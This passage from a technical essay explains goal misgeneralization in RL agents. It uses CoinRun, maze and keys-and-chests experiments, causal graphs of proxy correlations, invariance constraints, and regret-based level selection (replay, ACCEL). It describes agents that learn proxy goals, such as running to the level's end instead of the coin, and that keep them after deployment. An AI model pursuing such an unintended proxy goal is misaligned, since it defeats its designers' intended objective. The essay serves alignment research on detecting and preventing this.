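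Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward behind it. Some pairs of rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, for example when one is double the other. Other pairs lead to the same behaviour only in the environments the program has observed. Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level are indistinguishable only in this second sense, so a different kind of level can separate them.

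The causal graph helps the designer work out which kind of level that is. The designer can use it to predict how changing one part of the pipeline would change the levels, but it can't improve predictions about an agent whose training levels are fully known.

An agent can learn from new levels even if they give no reward. After standard training, the ACE agent in *CoinRun* explored 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by moving right, and saved the images from its first 50 time steps. It received no reward information in these levels, yet the paper classifies the result as correct goal generalization. The images alone must have helped, because the agent had never seen a coin away from the end of a level during standard training.

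### Which changes should break the correlation

The table gives predictions for one example of each source of the correlation. "Tested" means that researchers trained agents under the change and got the predicted result.

| Change | Level generator (coin at the end) | Selection (only mazes with cheese in the corner) | Path to reward (keys open chests) | Agent's policy (location reveals the signal) |
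|---|---|---|---|---|
| More seeds | No effect: every new level has the coin at the end. Tested. | No effect: the new levels pass through the same filter. Untested. | No effect: new layouts keep the same ratio. Tested. | Little effect: the agent can settle into fixed routes in new levels too. Untested. |
| Removing a filter | No effect: the generator puts the coin at the end without a filter. Untested. | Breaks the match: mazes with the cheese elsewhere return. Untested. | No effect, unless the filter controlled the ratio. Untested. | No effect, unless the discarded levels require other routes. Untested. |
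| Random object placement | Breaks the match: the coin and the end are usually apart. Tested. | Breaks the match, but any skew in the walls remains. Untested. | No effect: a key opens a chest wherever it lies. Tested. | Helps only if the agent's routes begin to overlap. Untested. |
| Varying the ratio of objects | No effect if any extra coins also lie at the end. Untested. | No effect if any extra cheese also lies in the corner. Untested. | Breaks the match: surplus keys are worthless. Tested. | No effect: the location still reveals the signal. Untested. |
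| Changing the reward | No effect if only the coin counts. Untested. | No effect if only the cheese counts. Untested. | Helps if it makes some keys worthless. Untested. | Helps if it leads the agent to take other routes. Tested. |
| Forcing unusual routes | No effect on the choice between coin and end: they stay together on every route. Untested. | No effect: the cheese stays in the corner on every route. Untested. | No effect: keys work on every route. Partly tested. | Breaks the match: the location no longer reveals the signal. Tested. |

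The tests vary in quality. For CoinRun, the only evidence about using more seeds is that 100,000 levels did not prevent the failure, since Langosco and colleagues did not compare different numbers of levels. In the keys-and-chests game, the evidence on unusual routes comes only from random starting positions. The test of a changed reward comes from Volodin and colleagues' food-and-keys grid world, not from the T-Maze.

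Forcing the agent off its usual route helps only if it then reaches the situations missing from its experience. In the Key2Door experiment of Suau and colleagues, random actions did not get the agent to those situations.

No recorded case directly tests the selection column. However, the equal-distribution argument lets us use results from mazes where the experimenters set the cheese's position by hand. If selecting mazes produces the same mix as setting the position by hand, training on the selected mazes should have the same result.

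Some rows of the table are more useful than others for finding the cause. Random placement should break the match between the coin and the end of the level but not the one between keys and chests, while varying the ratio of keys to chests should do the opposite. Adding seeds reveals little about the cause because the predicted effect is small or absent in every column. The predictions concern only the correlation, not how many altered levels an agent needs before it learns the true goal.

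The same reasoning helps predict whether an agent will fail after deployment. If the finished game always puts the coin at the end, an agent that runs there will always collect it, so the proxy does no harm. If the designer filtered the training mazes, the agent may fail as soon as it receives unfiltered ones. An agent that collects keys will waste time when keys outnumber chests, even if nothing else has changed. If the correlation comes from the agent's own policy, an obstacle that forces the agent onto another route can break the correlation, even if the generator stays the same.

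### Constraints for image classifiers

An image classifier trained to recognize birds may similarly rely on the background if most water birds in its training pictures appear in front of water. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) shows that the right remedy depends on how the misleading attribute came to correlate with the label.

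Their remedies are independence constraints, which training imposes on the features that the classifier extracts from an image. Let Y be the label, A the misleading attribute, and X_c the features that really determine the label. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same". The extracted features should satisfy whatever independence relations X_c satisfies:

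| Relation between attribute and label | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the attribute | The makers of a dataset choose a background to suit each bird | X_c ⊥ A given Y |
| They have a common cause | Patients whose X-rays were taken lying down are more often ill | X_c ⊥ A |
| Selection | An archive keeps only red zeros and green ones | X_c ⊥ A given Y |
| No relation | The angle of a digit varies regardless of which digit it is | Both |

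Caused and selected attributes therefore share a constraint, while confounded attributes need a different one. The sick bay helps to explain why. In the confounded case, the label is a common effect of X_c and the hidden cause C:

```
X_c → label ← C → attribute
```

X_c and the attribute are independent overall, but they correlate among images with the same label, just as scurvy and broken bones correlate among patients in the sick bay. A classifier that had to keep its features independent of the attribute within each label would therefore have to discard some of the features it needs. In the caused case, the label lies between X_c and the attribute, so holding the label fixed removes their correlation.

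Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint of this kind is valid for all the relations in the table, so any method that always uses the same one will fail on some dataset. The proof assumes that the features determine the label. They show in an appendix that if the label produces the features instead, the constraint that holds the label fixed is valid for every relation in the table.

They also give a rule for finding the relation from data that come from several domains, such as several hospitals:

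1. If the label has the same distribution in every domain among cases with the same attribute, the correlation comes from selection.
2. Otherwise, if the images have the same distribution in every domain among cases with the same attribute and label, the label causes the attribute.
3. If neither holds, there is a common cause.

The rule requires that the data record every attribute and that every attribute correlated with the label be related to it in the same way. It fails if the domains also differ in X_c, for example because one hospital treats more women. Someone who knows how the data arose must then supply the relation, and the constraints must compare only cases from the same domain.

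### Results with coloured and rotated digits

Kaur and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits in two classes. Colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but 10% in the test. They rotated the digits by 15 and 60 degrees in training and 90 degrees in the test. They also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a classifier that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. One that used only colour would reach about 85% in training but 10% in the test, which explains why ordinary training favours colour.

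Their method, CACM, asks the user how each attribute relates to the label and then adds a penalty for violating the matching constraint. The table shows its test accuracy alongside ordinary training and four other methods:

| Method | Colour only | Rotation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| IB-IRM | 49.9% | 61.4% | 49.3% |
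| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| C-MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM did much better than the others when colour was misleading, but no better when only rotation changed. Its accuracy with both attributes was 54.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Part of CACM's advantage came from receiving the colour of each training image, while the other methods received only the domain. To check this, Kaur and colleagues divided synthetic data into domains according to the misleading attribute, so that the other methods could use it too. The best of those methods then reached 75.0%, compared with 89.3% for CACM.

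Another experiment compares different constraints within the same method. It uses pictures of toys in which the lighting correlates with the type of toy, and the domains contain different toys. The correct constraint, which holds both label and domain fixed, gave 85.4% accuracy. Holding only the label fixed gave 79.7%, holding only the domain fixed gave 76.2%, and holding neither fixed gave 72.7%. Even the wrong constraints beat ordinary training, which uses no constraint and gave 65.5%. But with a heavier penalty, accuracy under a wrong constraint fell below 40%.

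These results date from 2022, and the image experiments cover only caused and unrelated attributes. Kaur and colleagues used simple synthetic data for confounding and selection. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) studied a related question in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, using synthetic data from a known causal graph. They varied the share of training examples in which they had set a variable by hand, but did not compare constraints.

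When the task was easy, classifiers trained in the ordinary way relied on the misleading feature only once the share of examples in which it disagreed with the true feature fell to about 1%. On harder tasks, a larger share of these examples made the classifier more reliable, and so did a larger network. But when the true feature could not predict the label perfectly and there were few of these examples, larger networks were more likely to use the misleading feature. The causal graph was the same throughout, so one could not have predicted these differences from it.

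### Why the constraints do not carry over to CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. An invariant predictor relies on relations that stay the same across training domains, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) is one way to learn such a predictor. These methods need domains in which the misleading relation varies, as in Colored MNIST, where colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. In standard CoinRun levels, the coin is at the end for every seed, so dividing the levels into domains creates no such variation.

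To apply the constraints anyway, let Y be whether the agent gets the reward and A whether it reaches the end. In training, Y = A. Let φ stand for the features that the agent's network extracts. The two constraints then become:

- φ ⊥ A given Y. Among episodes with the same reward, A never varies, so all possible features satisfy the constraint. It cannot favour the coin.
- φ ⊥ A. Since A = Y, this also requires φ ⊥ Y, so the features may not contain any information about the reward. The agent would have to ignore the coin as well as the end.

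The rule for finding the relation also fails. In every domain, knowing whether the agent reached the end is enough to know whether it got the reward, so the first condition always holds. The rule then attributes the match to selection even though the generator produced it.

In the keys-and-chests environment, the number of keys varies, and an agent can hold a key without having opened a chest. But Kaur and colleagues assume that the attribute does not cause the label, whereas keys do cause reward. Constraining the agent's features to be independent of keys would remove information it needs to open chests.

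The constraints might work better in the Frozen T-Maze, where the correlation appears only once the agent settles on its routes, so early and late experience could serve as two domains. However, a large store of early experience was already enough for DQN, so the constraints might not be necessary.

Choosing the penalty's weight would be another problem. Kaur and colleagues made such choices with a validation set that resembled the test data. In CoinRun, such a set would need levels where the coin is away from the end, and a designer who had those levels could add them to training instead.

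### Finding the cause in the game's code

Game designers have an advantage over most people who train image classifiers, because they can read the program that produced their data. They can also run it again with one line changed. Four checks should show which columns of the table apply, and none of them requires training an agent:

1. Play the training levels with random actions. If the proxy and the reward come apart, the agent's policy contributes to the correlation. In the Frozen T-Maze they do, whereas in CoinRun even a random player that reaches the end also gets the coin.
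2. Generate levels without the filters and compare them with the training levels. If the correlation weakens, selection contributes.
3. Change the proxy in a training level and work out whether the best achievable reward changes. If it does, as with keys when chests are plentiful, the proxy lies on the path to reward.
4. Look at the code that places the objects. If one position depends on the other, or both depend on the same variable, the generator produces the correlation.

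A correlation can have several sources, so it makes sense to run all the checks even if the first one succeeds.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* specifies that CoinRun's seeds are reproducible, so a designer can build the same level twice, once with the original rule for placing the coin and once with a new rule. The comparison isolates the effect of the coin's placement only if the rest of the level stays the same. If the program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, an extra draw for the coin could shift the later draws and change the obstacles. Using a separate sequence for the coin avoids this.

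Another option is to edit finished levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines edits for its rebuilt maze that add or remove a wall, or move the mouse's starting point, without moving the cheese. A separate edit moves the cheese to a random position, which may be the corner again. Only this edit can separate the cheese from the corner, but the others can still affect what the agent learns from a level because they may make the cheese reachable or unreachable.

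### Parents, siblings and children

An older classification, from work on Goodhart's law, sorts proxies by their position in the causal graph relative to the target, which is what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people rely on it for control. A parent causes the target, a sibling shares a cause with it, and a child is an effect of it. If an admiral wants healthy sailors, fruit is a parent of health and worn sails are a sibling of scurvy. The number of patients in the sick bay is a child of the crew's health, and the admiral could reduce it by turning patients away, without curing anyone.

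The classification works well for keys. Collecting keys is a causal parent of opening chests, though, as with many parents, collecting more stops helping once the agent has enough. Moving right is also a parent of touching the coin, as long as the coin is to the agent's right. Collecting keys and moving right therefore both belong in the "path to reward" column.

The distinction between parents and siblings is less clear in CoinRun. The place where the level ends determines the positions of both the end wall and the coin, so it is a parent of the coin's position, and the wall's position is a sibling. Whether the agent's proxy counts as a parent or a sibling therefore depends on whether "the end" means the place where the level stops or the wall. Among the events of an episode, reaching the end and touching the coin are siblings, because both depend on the agent's route.

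Selection doesn't fit any of the three categories, because it links variables that share an effect instead of a cause. Calling these variables siblings would suggest looking for a common cause to adjust for, but the designer should instead remove the filter that selects on their shared effect.

The classification describes one fixed graph, so it fits correlations from the agent's policy for only part of training, because training changes the graph. In the Frozen T-Maze, the signal becomes a parent of the agent's location only under the learned policy.

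None of the four recorded cases clearly involves a child proxy. CoinRun contains a possible one, since touching the coin ends the episode. An agent could in principle learn to seek the end of the episode instead of the coin. But dying also ends the episode and earns nothing, so the standard levels already give the agent evidence against this proxy.

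## Changing the training levels: random placement and selection by regret

A designer can predict from the causal graphs that moving the coin or the cheese in some training levels will break its match with the proxy, but not how many levels need to change. In the experiments so far, changing about 1% of levels was enough in one game, while two others needed about 10%.

### Random coins in CoinRun

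Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. They then counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much rarer, and larger shares made it rarer still. If they used their default of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. They tested no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one may be enough.

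*Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be placed. The generator drew the coin's horizontal position from this range, in steps of 10% of the level's length, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. Agents that trained with the coin in the last 20% of the level also collected coins elsewhere in the level. These agents had a memory and trained with V-MPO, a different algorithm from the one Langosco and colleagues used, so the remedy doesn't depend on their set-up. Agents that trained on standard levels earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, a more complete failure than Langosco and colleagues observed.

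Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to any reachable place in a few levels. The other experiment placed it at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length. If these positions were equally likely, the coin was away from the end in two thirds of the levels, but never by more than a fifth of the level's length. This short distance may have been enough because an agent that runs right passes through every part of the level. If it learns in the last fifth to touch the coin when the coin comes into view, the same habit works everywhere else.

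### Cheese near the corner

In a maze, the route to the corner misses most of the other squares. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was already an imperfect proxy in training.

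The result is less surprising given how little reward the proxy loses in training. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a 4-by-4 region, it is outside the exact corner in 15 of 16 levels, or 94%. But suppose the mouse goes to the corner first and then looks around for the cheese, which takes 20 extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, it still earns 0.999²⁰, or 98%, of what it would have earned by going straight to the cheese. Going to the exact corner first therefore reduces the reward in nearly every level, but only slightly, and a policy of going to the upper right and looking around loses little reward in any level. That policy fails in the test, where the cheese may be on the other side of the maze.

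The designer therefore has to consider how much the proxy costs in the altered levels as well as how many there are.

### Cheese on a dish

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides the most systematic measurements. It adds a third game, cheese on a dish, to the rebuilt corner maze and keys-and-chests game. The new game is loosely based on the yellow-line case. The mouse searches a 13-by-13 grid with a piece of cheese and a dish. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and reaching the dish earns nothing, but either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish can no longer get the cheese.

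In most training levels the cheese lies on the dish, and in distinguishing levels the generator places the two independently. A reconstructed graph of the positions looks like this:

```
Cheese on the dish:      place of the dish ← shared place → place of the cheese
Distinguishing levels:   place of the dish                  place of the cheese
```

The shared place is a common cause, like the end of the level in CoinRun. It also changes from level to level, so no fixed location can serve as a proxy, and the mouse has to follow one object or the other.

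For each game, the researchers wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for distinguishing levels, then mixed the two. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the mix, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In standard training, called domain randomization, the agent gets a fresh random batch of levels from this mix before each update.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training stopped producing the proxy |
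|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese at a random place | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well in ordinary levels. In the two cheese games, they also reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing levels. Their low returns were therefore due to pursuing the wrong goal, not a lack of skill.

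Even a 1% share amounts to many levels. The agents in the cheese games trained for 200 million steps in batches of 256 levels with 128 steps each, or about 1.56 million levels in total. At 1%, the corner agent encountered roughly 15,600 mazes with the cheese away from the corner and still learned to go to the corner.

### Why a rare failure may go uncorrected

The paper's first theorem explains how an agent can keep the proxy despite thousands of such levels. It uses four quantities:

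- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their share after training, and is larger than α.
- C is a minimum loss. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal.
- ε is a tolerance. Real training stops a little short of perfection, so the theorem assumes that it may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

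All returns lie between 0 and 1, and every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that, after training, gets the best possible return under the proxy goal but falls more than βC short of the best return under the true goal.

The proof takes a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels this costs nothing. In distinguishing levels it can cost at most 1, the whole range of possible returns. Averaged over the training levels,

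V_train(proxy policy) ≥ V_train(best policy) − α

If 2% of the levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.02 on average, so training with a tolerance of 0.02 may accept it. If every level after training is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.5.

The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. A policy that seeks the true goal also lies within the tolerance, and the theorem does not imply that either policy is more likely. In CoinRun, for example, if an agent that runs to the end misses half of the randomly placed coins, it loses only 1% of its reward when 2% of the levels have random coins. A tolerance of 0.01 would have allowed that agent, but the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on this mix of levels mostly learned to get the coin.

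Nor does a share above ε rule out the failure, because the proof assumes that the proxy loses everything in a distinguishing level. If it loses only L on average, it stays within the tolerance as long as

α · L ≤ ε

Longer training should lower the tolerance, and an extra experiment with cheese on a dish is consistent with this. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped going to the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to stop this behavior than most of the regret-based methods described below did in 200 million. The experiment used only three runs per setting.

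### Why the thresholds differ

The inequality may partly explain why keys and chests needed ten times as many distinguishing levels as cheese on a dish. A mouse that goes to the empty dish loses nearly all of the return, so L may be about 0.9. Collecting surplus keys loses much less, about 6% of the return for the 60-step detour in the earlier example. With a tolerance of 0.006, the proxy could persist until distinguishing levels made up 0.006/0.9, or 0.7%, of the dish game and 0.006/0.06, or 10%, of the keys game.

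These figures are close to the measured thresholds, but that is weak evidence, since the tolerance of 0.006 is a guess that happens to fit. The corner maze also doesn't follow the pattern. A mouse that waits in the corner also loses nearly everything, so the threshold should have been about 1%, but it was about 10%.

Lack of practice might account for the difference. In the dish game, the cheese and dish can be anywhere, so the mouse learns to find its way to any square even on ordinary levels. It then only has to learn which object to go to. In the corner maze, the mouse goes to the same square on every ordinary level, so it has to learn every other route from the distinguishing levels.

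Maps of the agents' performance are consistent with this. The researchers took one maze layout, moved the cheese through 122 squares, and recorded each agent's return for each position. Agents trained on larger shares of distinguishing levels could reach the cheese in more of the squares, and some agents failed in particular squares. An agent that simply switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese would probably start succeeding almost everywhere at once. But each map shows a single training run, and no experiment separates lack of practice from other explanations.

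The thresholds also depend on how the agent's input encodes the game. In these games, the input is a stack of grids, each marking the squares that hold one kind of object. In the main dish experiment, the researchers marked the dish with six identical grids and the cheese with only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they used a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels, and adding grids made the failure much more likely. As with the classifiers of Sreekumar and Boddeti, the threshold therefore doesn't follow from the causal graph alone.

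### Minimax expected regret

Adding 10% distinguishing levels is easy for a designer who already knows the proxy. Selecting levels by regret is meant to work without that knowledge. An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets:

G(π, level) = V(best policy, level) − V(π, level)

Suppose the shortest route to the cheese would earn a reward of 0.98. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there has a regret of 0.98. The same mouse has zero regret if the cheese is in that corner or can't be reached.

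Now imagine an adversary that looks at the agent's policy and picks the mix of levels, Λ, with the highest average regret. Training for minimax expected regret means looking for the policy that does best against this adversary:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best true return on whatever mix of levels it meets after training. The agent sees the whole level, so some policy plays every level perfectly. That policy has zero regret whatever the adversary picks, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets after training.

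This result depends on the adversary being able to pick any level the agent may later face, not on the share of distinguishing levels in ordinary training. If the adversary always comes within η of the highest possible regret, the bound becomes ε + η.

The proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant. If two levels look the same but call for different actions, no policy can have zero regret in both. A version of the theorem for such games adds a correction, which can be large if the levels after training would allow much less regret than the adversary's levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can stagnate in these games. Once the agent's regret reaches its lowest guaranteed bound, the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall further. The paper proposes a refined objective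 to deal with this. The three grid games avoid the problem because the mouse sees the whole maze. In the original CoinRun, the agent sees only the area around it, so the simple version of Theorem 2 would not apply.

The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler method, having the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return, but the agents then failed even in ordinary levels. In the corner maze, the adversary mostly chose levels with unreachable cheese, from which the agent can learn nothing. These levels made up about 80% of its stock for most training mixes, compared with 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator.

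### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

No program can search every possible maze for the one with the highest regret, so practical methods use a stock of promising levels. The version of prioritized level replay in these experiments repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws a batch of new levels from the training mix. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each.
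2. The program adds the levels with the highest estimated regret to a stock of 4,096 and discards those with the lowest.
3. It then draws a batch from the stock, favouring levels with high estimated regret. The agent trains on this batch, and the program updates the estimates.

On average, the program runs the third step once for every two batches of new levels. The agent trains only on levels that have already entered the stock.

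ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a step after each round of training. The program makes 12 random edits to each level the agent has just trained on, estimates the agent's regret in the edited copies, and keeps those with the highest regret. In the main experiments with the corner maze, it edited only the walls or the mouse's starting point, so the edits never moved the cheese into or out of the corner.

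Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return, and the researchers compared two. The exact version computes it with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible in small mazes but not in most games. The estimated version uses the highest return from any earlier attempt at the same level. The program then subtracts the current agent's average return from whichever estimate is used.

The agent's failures now affect which levels it plays next:

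```
place of the cheese → agent's return ← agent's policy
place of the cheese → best return
agent's return → estimated regret ← best return
estimated regret → level kept → next training levels → later policy
```

This is selection, as when a designer keeps only mazes with the cheese in the corner, but the condition for choosing a maze changes as the agent learns. While the mouse runs to the corner, the program favours mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Once the mouse has learned to find the cheese in a maze, its regret there falls and the program prioritises other mazes.

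### How much selection can change the mix

Suppose that distinguishing levels make up a share α of the supply and that the program keeps them k times as often as other levels. Their share of the training levels is then

k·α / (k·α + 1 − α)

With k = 50, selection changes the mix as follows:

| Share of the supply | Share of the training levels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
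| 0% | 0% |

The agent may need about 10% distinguishing levels, as it did in the corner maze. If they make up 1% of the supply, keeping them 50 times as often as other levels is more than enough. If they make up only 0.1%, the program would have to keep them 111 times as often. Selection can't help if the supply has none.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. In the corner maze with 1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training failed, but agents learned the true goal with both methods and both ways of calculating regret. As the share fell, selection produced fewer distinguishing levels, and most versions eventually failed. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

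In the cheese games, when 0.001% of the supplied levels are distinguishing and each batch has an assumed 256 new levels, ACCEL draws about 1.56 million new levels during training, of which about 16 are distinguishing. Replay draws twice as many because it spends more of its time on new levels, but it can only use each one as it is. ACCEL can turn a single maze with the cheese away from the corner into many variants with different walls and starting points, which probably explains much of its advantage.

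Selection about doubled the training time for the cheese games, from 40 minutes with ordinary training to about 80 with either method, because the agent also has to play levels that it doesn't learn from. But the experiment with 1.5 billion steps suggests that ordinary training for the same computing time would have been less effective when distinguishing levels were very rare.

The researchers also restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a region around the corner. Ordinary training gave low returns for every region size. Selection by regret increased the share of these levels and led some agents to seek the cheese anywhere in the maze. The region experiment of Langosco and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out that an agent can learn this wider goal from cheese placed only near the corner.

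### When estimated regret misleads

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than drawing levels at random, and its estimates did not raise the share of distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in the same game with the same edits, so the estimates must have caused the failure.

The researchers suggest that the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when there are only three chests. Suppose the best possible return in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests is 2.94, but the agent always collects surplus keys first and earns 1.78. Its true regret is 1.16. If no earlier attempt did better, the estimated regret is 1.78 − 1.78 = 0, and the program discards the level. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent might average 2.6 but have once earned 2.9 by luck. The estimated regret is then 0.3, so the program keeps the level.

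Regret is easier to estimate in the corner maze, because a mouse on its way to the corner sometimes comes across the cheese. A single success brings the estimate of the highest return close to its true value, so the estimated regret is high if the mouse misses the cheese in later attempts.

A bad regret estimate can do more harm in ACCEL than in replay. Replay only keeps the wrong levels, but ACCEL also fills the stock with edited copies of them. This fits the finding that ACCEL did worse than replay when both used estimated regret in this game.

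Research in 2026 has confirmed that these estimates are a weak point. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), exact regret can't be calculated in complex games because that requires the optimal policy. The paper instead selects levels by learnability, which is p(1 − p) for an agent that succeeds with probability p. A distinguishing maze where the mouse finds the cheese 5% of the time would score 0.0475 and correctly rank above one where it succeeds 99% of the time, which would score 0.0099. But if the mouse never finds the cheese, the maze would score zero and the program would overlook it, just as it does with estimated regret.

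Other common scores depend on the critic. *PACE* (2026) warns that errors in the critic's estimates can distort the scores used in replay and ACCEL. Proxy goals could worsen this distortion. Positive value loss, one of these scores, counts only outcomes better than the critic predicted. The CoinRun critic gave high estimates at the end wall whether or not the coin was there. If a maze critic did the same for the corner, a mouse that reached an empty corner would do worse than predicted, which would add nothing to the score.

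*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called Maximised Negative Advantage and finds that it identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. If the score responds to outcomes worse than predicted, it might also pick out mazes with an empty corner. A search found no study from 2026 that tests any of these scores on proxy goals, or that disputes the results of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The obvious experiment would be to repeat the keys-and-chests runs with the new scores instead of the old estimate.

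### Levels that the generator never produces

Distinguishing levels make up 0% of standard CoinRun levels, so replay has none to select. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general form of this limit. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but pursuing one of them elsewhere performs very badly on the other. If we know only that the training method produces a capable agent that does well in training, the agent may have learned the wrong goal.

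ACCEL can escape this limit if its edits are able to create distinguishing levels. The researchers compared four kinds of edits in their games. For the corner maze, these were:

| Edits to each level | What happens to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to the walls or starting point | It stays where it was | The version in the main experiments |
| 11 of these, then one to the cheese | It moves to a random place with probability α and otherwise to the corner | Less robust than the main version |
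| 12, each with a 1 in 12 chance of affecting the cheese | It stays in place in about 35% of copies, and otherwise moves by the same rule | Between the two |
| 11 to the walls or starting point, then one to the cheese | It always moves to a random place | Distinguishing levels fill the stock even when α = 0 |

The second version did worse than the first because its edits usually put the cheese in the corner, even if it had been elsewhere in the maze. The fourth version worked without any distinguishing levels in the supply, and with both exact and estimated regret.

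The success at 0% is due to intervention as well as selection, because the edit sets the cheese's position and selection by regret then raises the share of the new levels. A designer who can write this edit could also add the same levels to ordinary training as 10% of the mix.

Regret is more useful when the designer doesn't know which variable matters. A program could vary everything the game allows and use the agent's failures to choose which changes to keep. But someone still has to decide what the program can change. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deploying an agent, and that even in image classification the training data often lack some of these kinds.

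### The reward has to be right in rare levels

Both theorems assume that the true goal is also rewarded in distinguishing levels. This is easy to satisfy in the corner maze, because reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 wherever the cheese is. The yellow-line case is harder, because the designer has to decide whether the line or the gem should be rewarded before adding levels with a red line and a yellow gem.

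*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that rewards are often wrong in exactly these unusual situations, and suggests that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there. Selection by regret could make a mistake in the reward more harmful. Suppose a bug makes 1% of the mazes reward the mouse for returning to its starting square instead of reaching the cheese. An agent that correctly seeks the cheese then earns nothing in those mazes, so it has high regret according to the faulty reward. If the program keeps those mazes fifty times as often as others, they make up 34% of training, and the agent learns to return to its starting square.

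## What decides the learned goal when the training levels fit several

The causal graph explains why training on standard CoinRun levels cannot separate seeking the coin from running to the end, but not why agents learn to run to the end, since the rewards are equally consistent with seeking the coin.

When several goals fit the training levels equally well, inductive bias decides which one the agent learns. Inductive bias is whatever in the network and the training algorithm favours one solution over the others. Langosco and colleagues argue that varied environments and proxies are both common, so goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive bias. The graphs so far have no node for inductive bias because they describe the game and what happens in it. One could add a node for the network and the algorithm, with an arrow to the trained agent, but the arrow would not show which goal they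 favour.

A rule from probability theory separates the two influences. Suppose a given network and algorithm have certain odds of settling on the end over the coin. Evidence from training multiplies those odds:

odds after training = odds before training × (how well the end fits the rewards / how well the coin fits them)

In standard levels, the fraction is always 1, so if the bias favours the end by nine to one, the odds are still nine to one after 100,000 levels. Training algorithms do not literally apply this rule, but it suggests measuring the bias by training many agents on the same kind of levels with different random seeds and counting how many learn each goal.

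### The yellow line

CoinRun and the corner maze set an object against a place. In the yellow-line case, Langosco and colleagues put the line at a random spot in each training maze, so no fixed place could serve as a proxy. The agent could still recognize the line by its colour or by its shape. A reconstructed graph looks like this:

```
choice of object → colour → screen → route → reached the object → reward
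choice of object → shape  → screen
```

Although the choice of object looks like a common cause because it determines both colour and shape, the designers made the same choice in every training level. Neither colour nor shape ever varied, just as the cheese never left the corner. Separating the two requires changing one while keeping the other, which the test levels did with a red line and a yellow gem.

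The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding occasions when it had to pass through the red line to reach it. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner. The true rate is between about 82% and 94% if we consider only sampling error, but that range does not account for differences between training runs. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

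One might conclude that these networks find colour easier to learn than shape. A larger follow-up suggests a different explanation.

### A thousand agents and three colour channels

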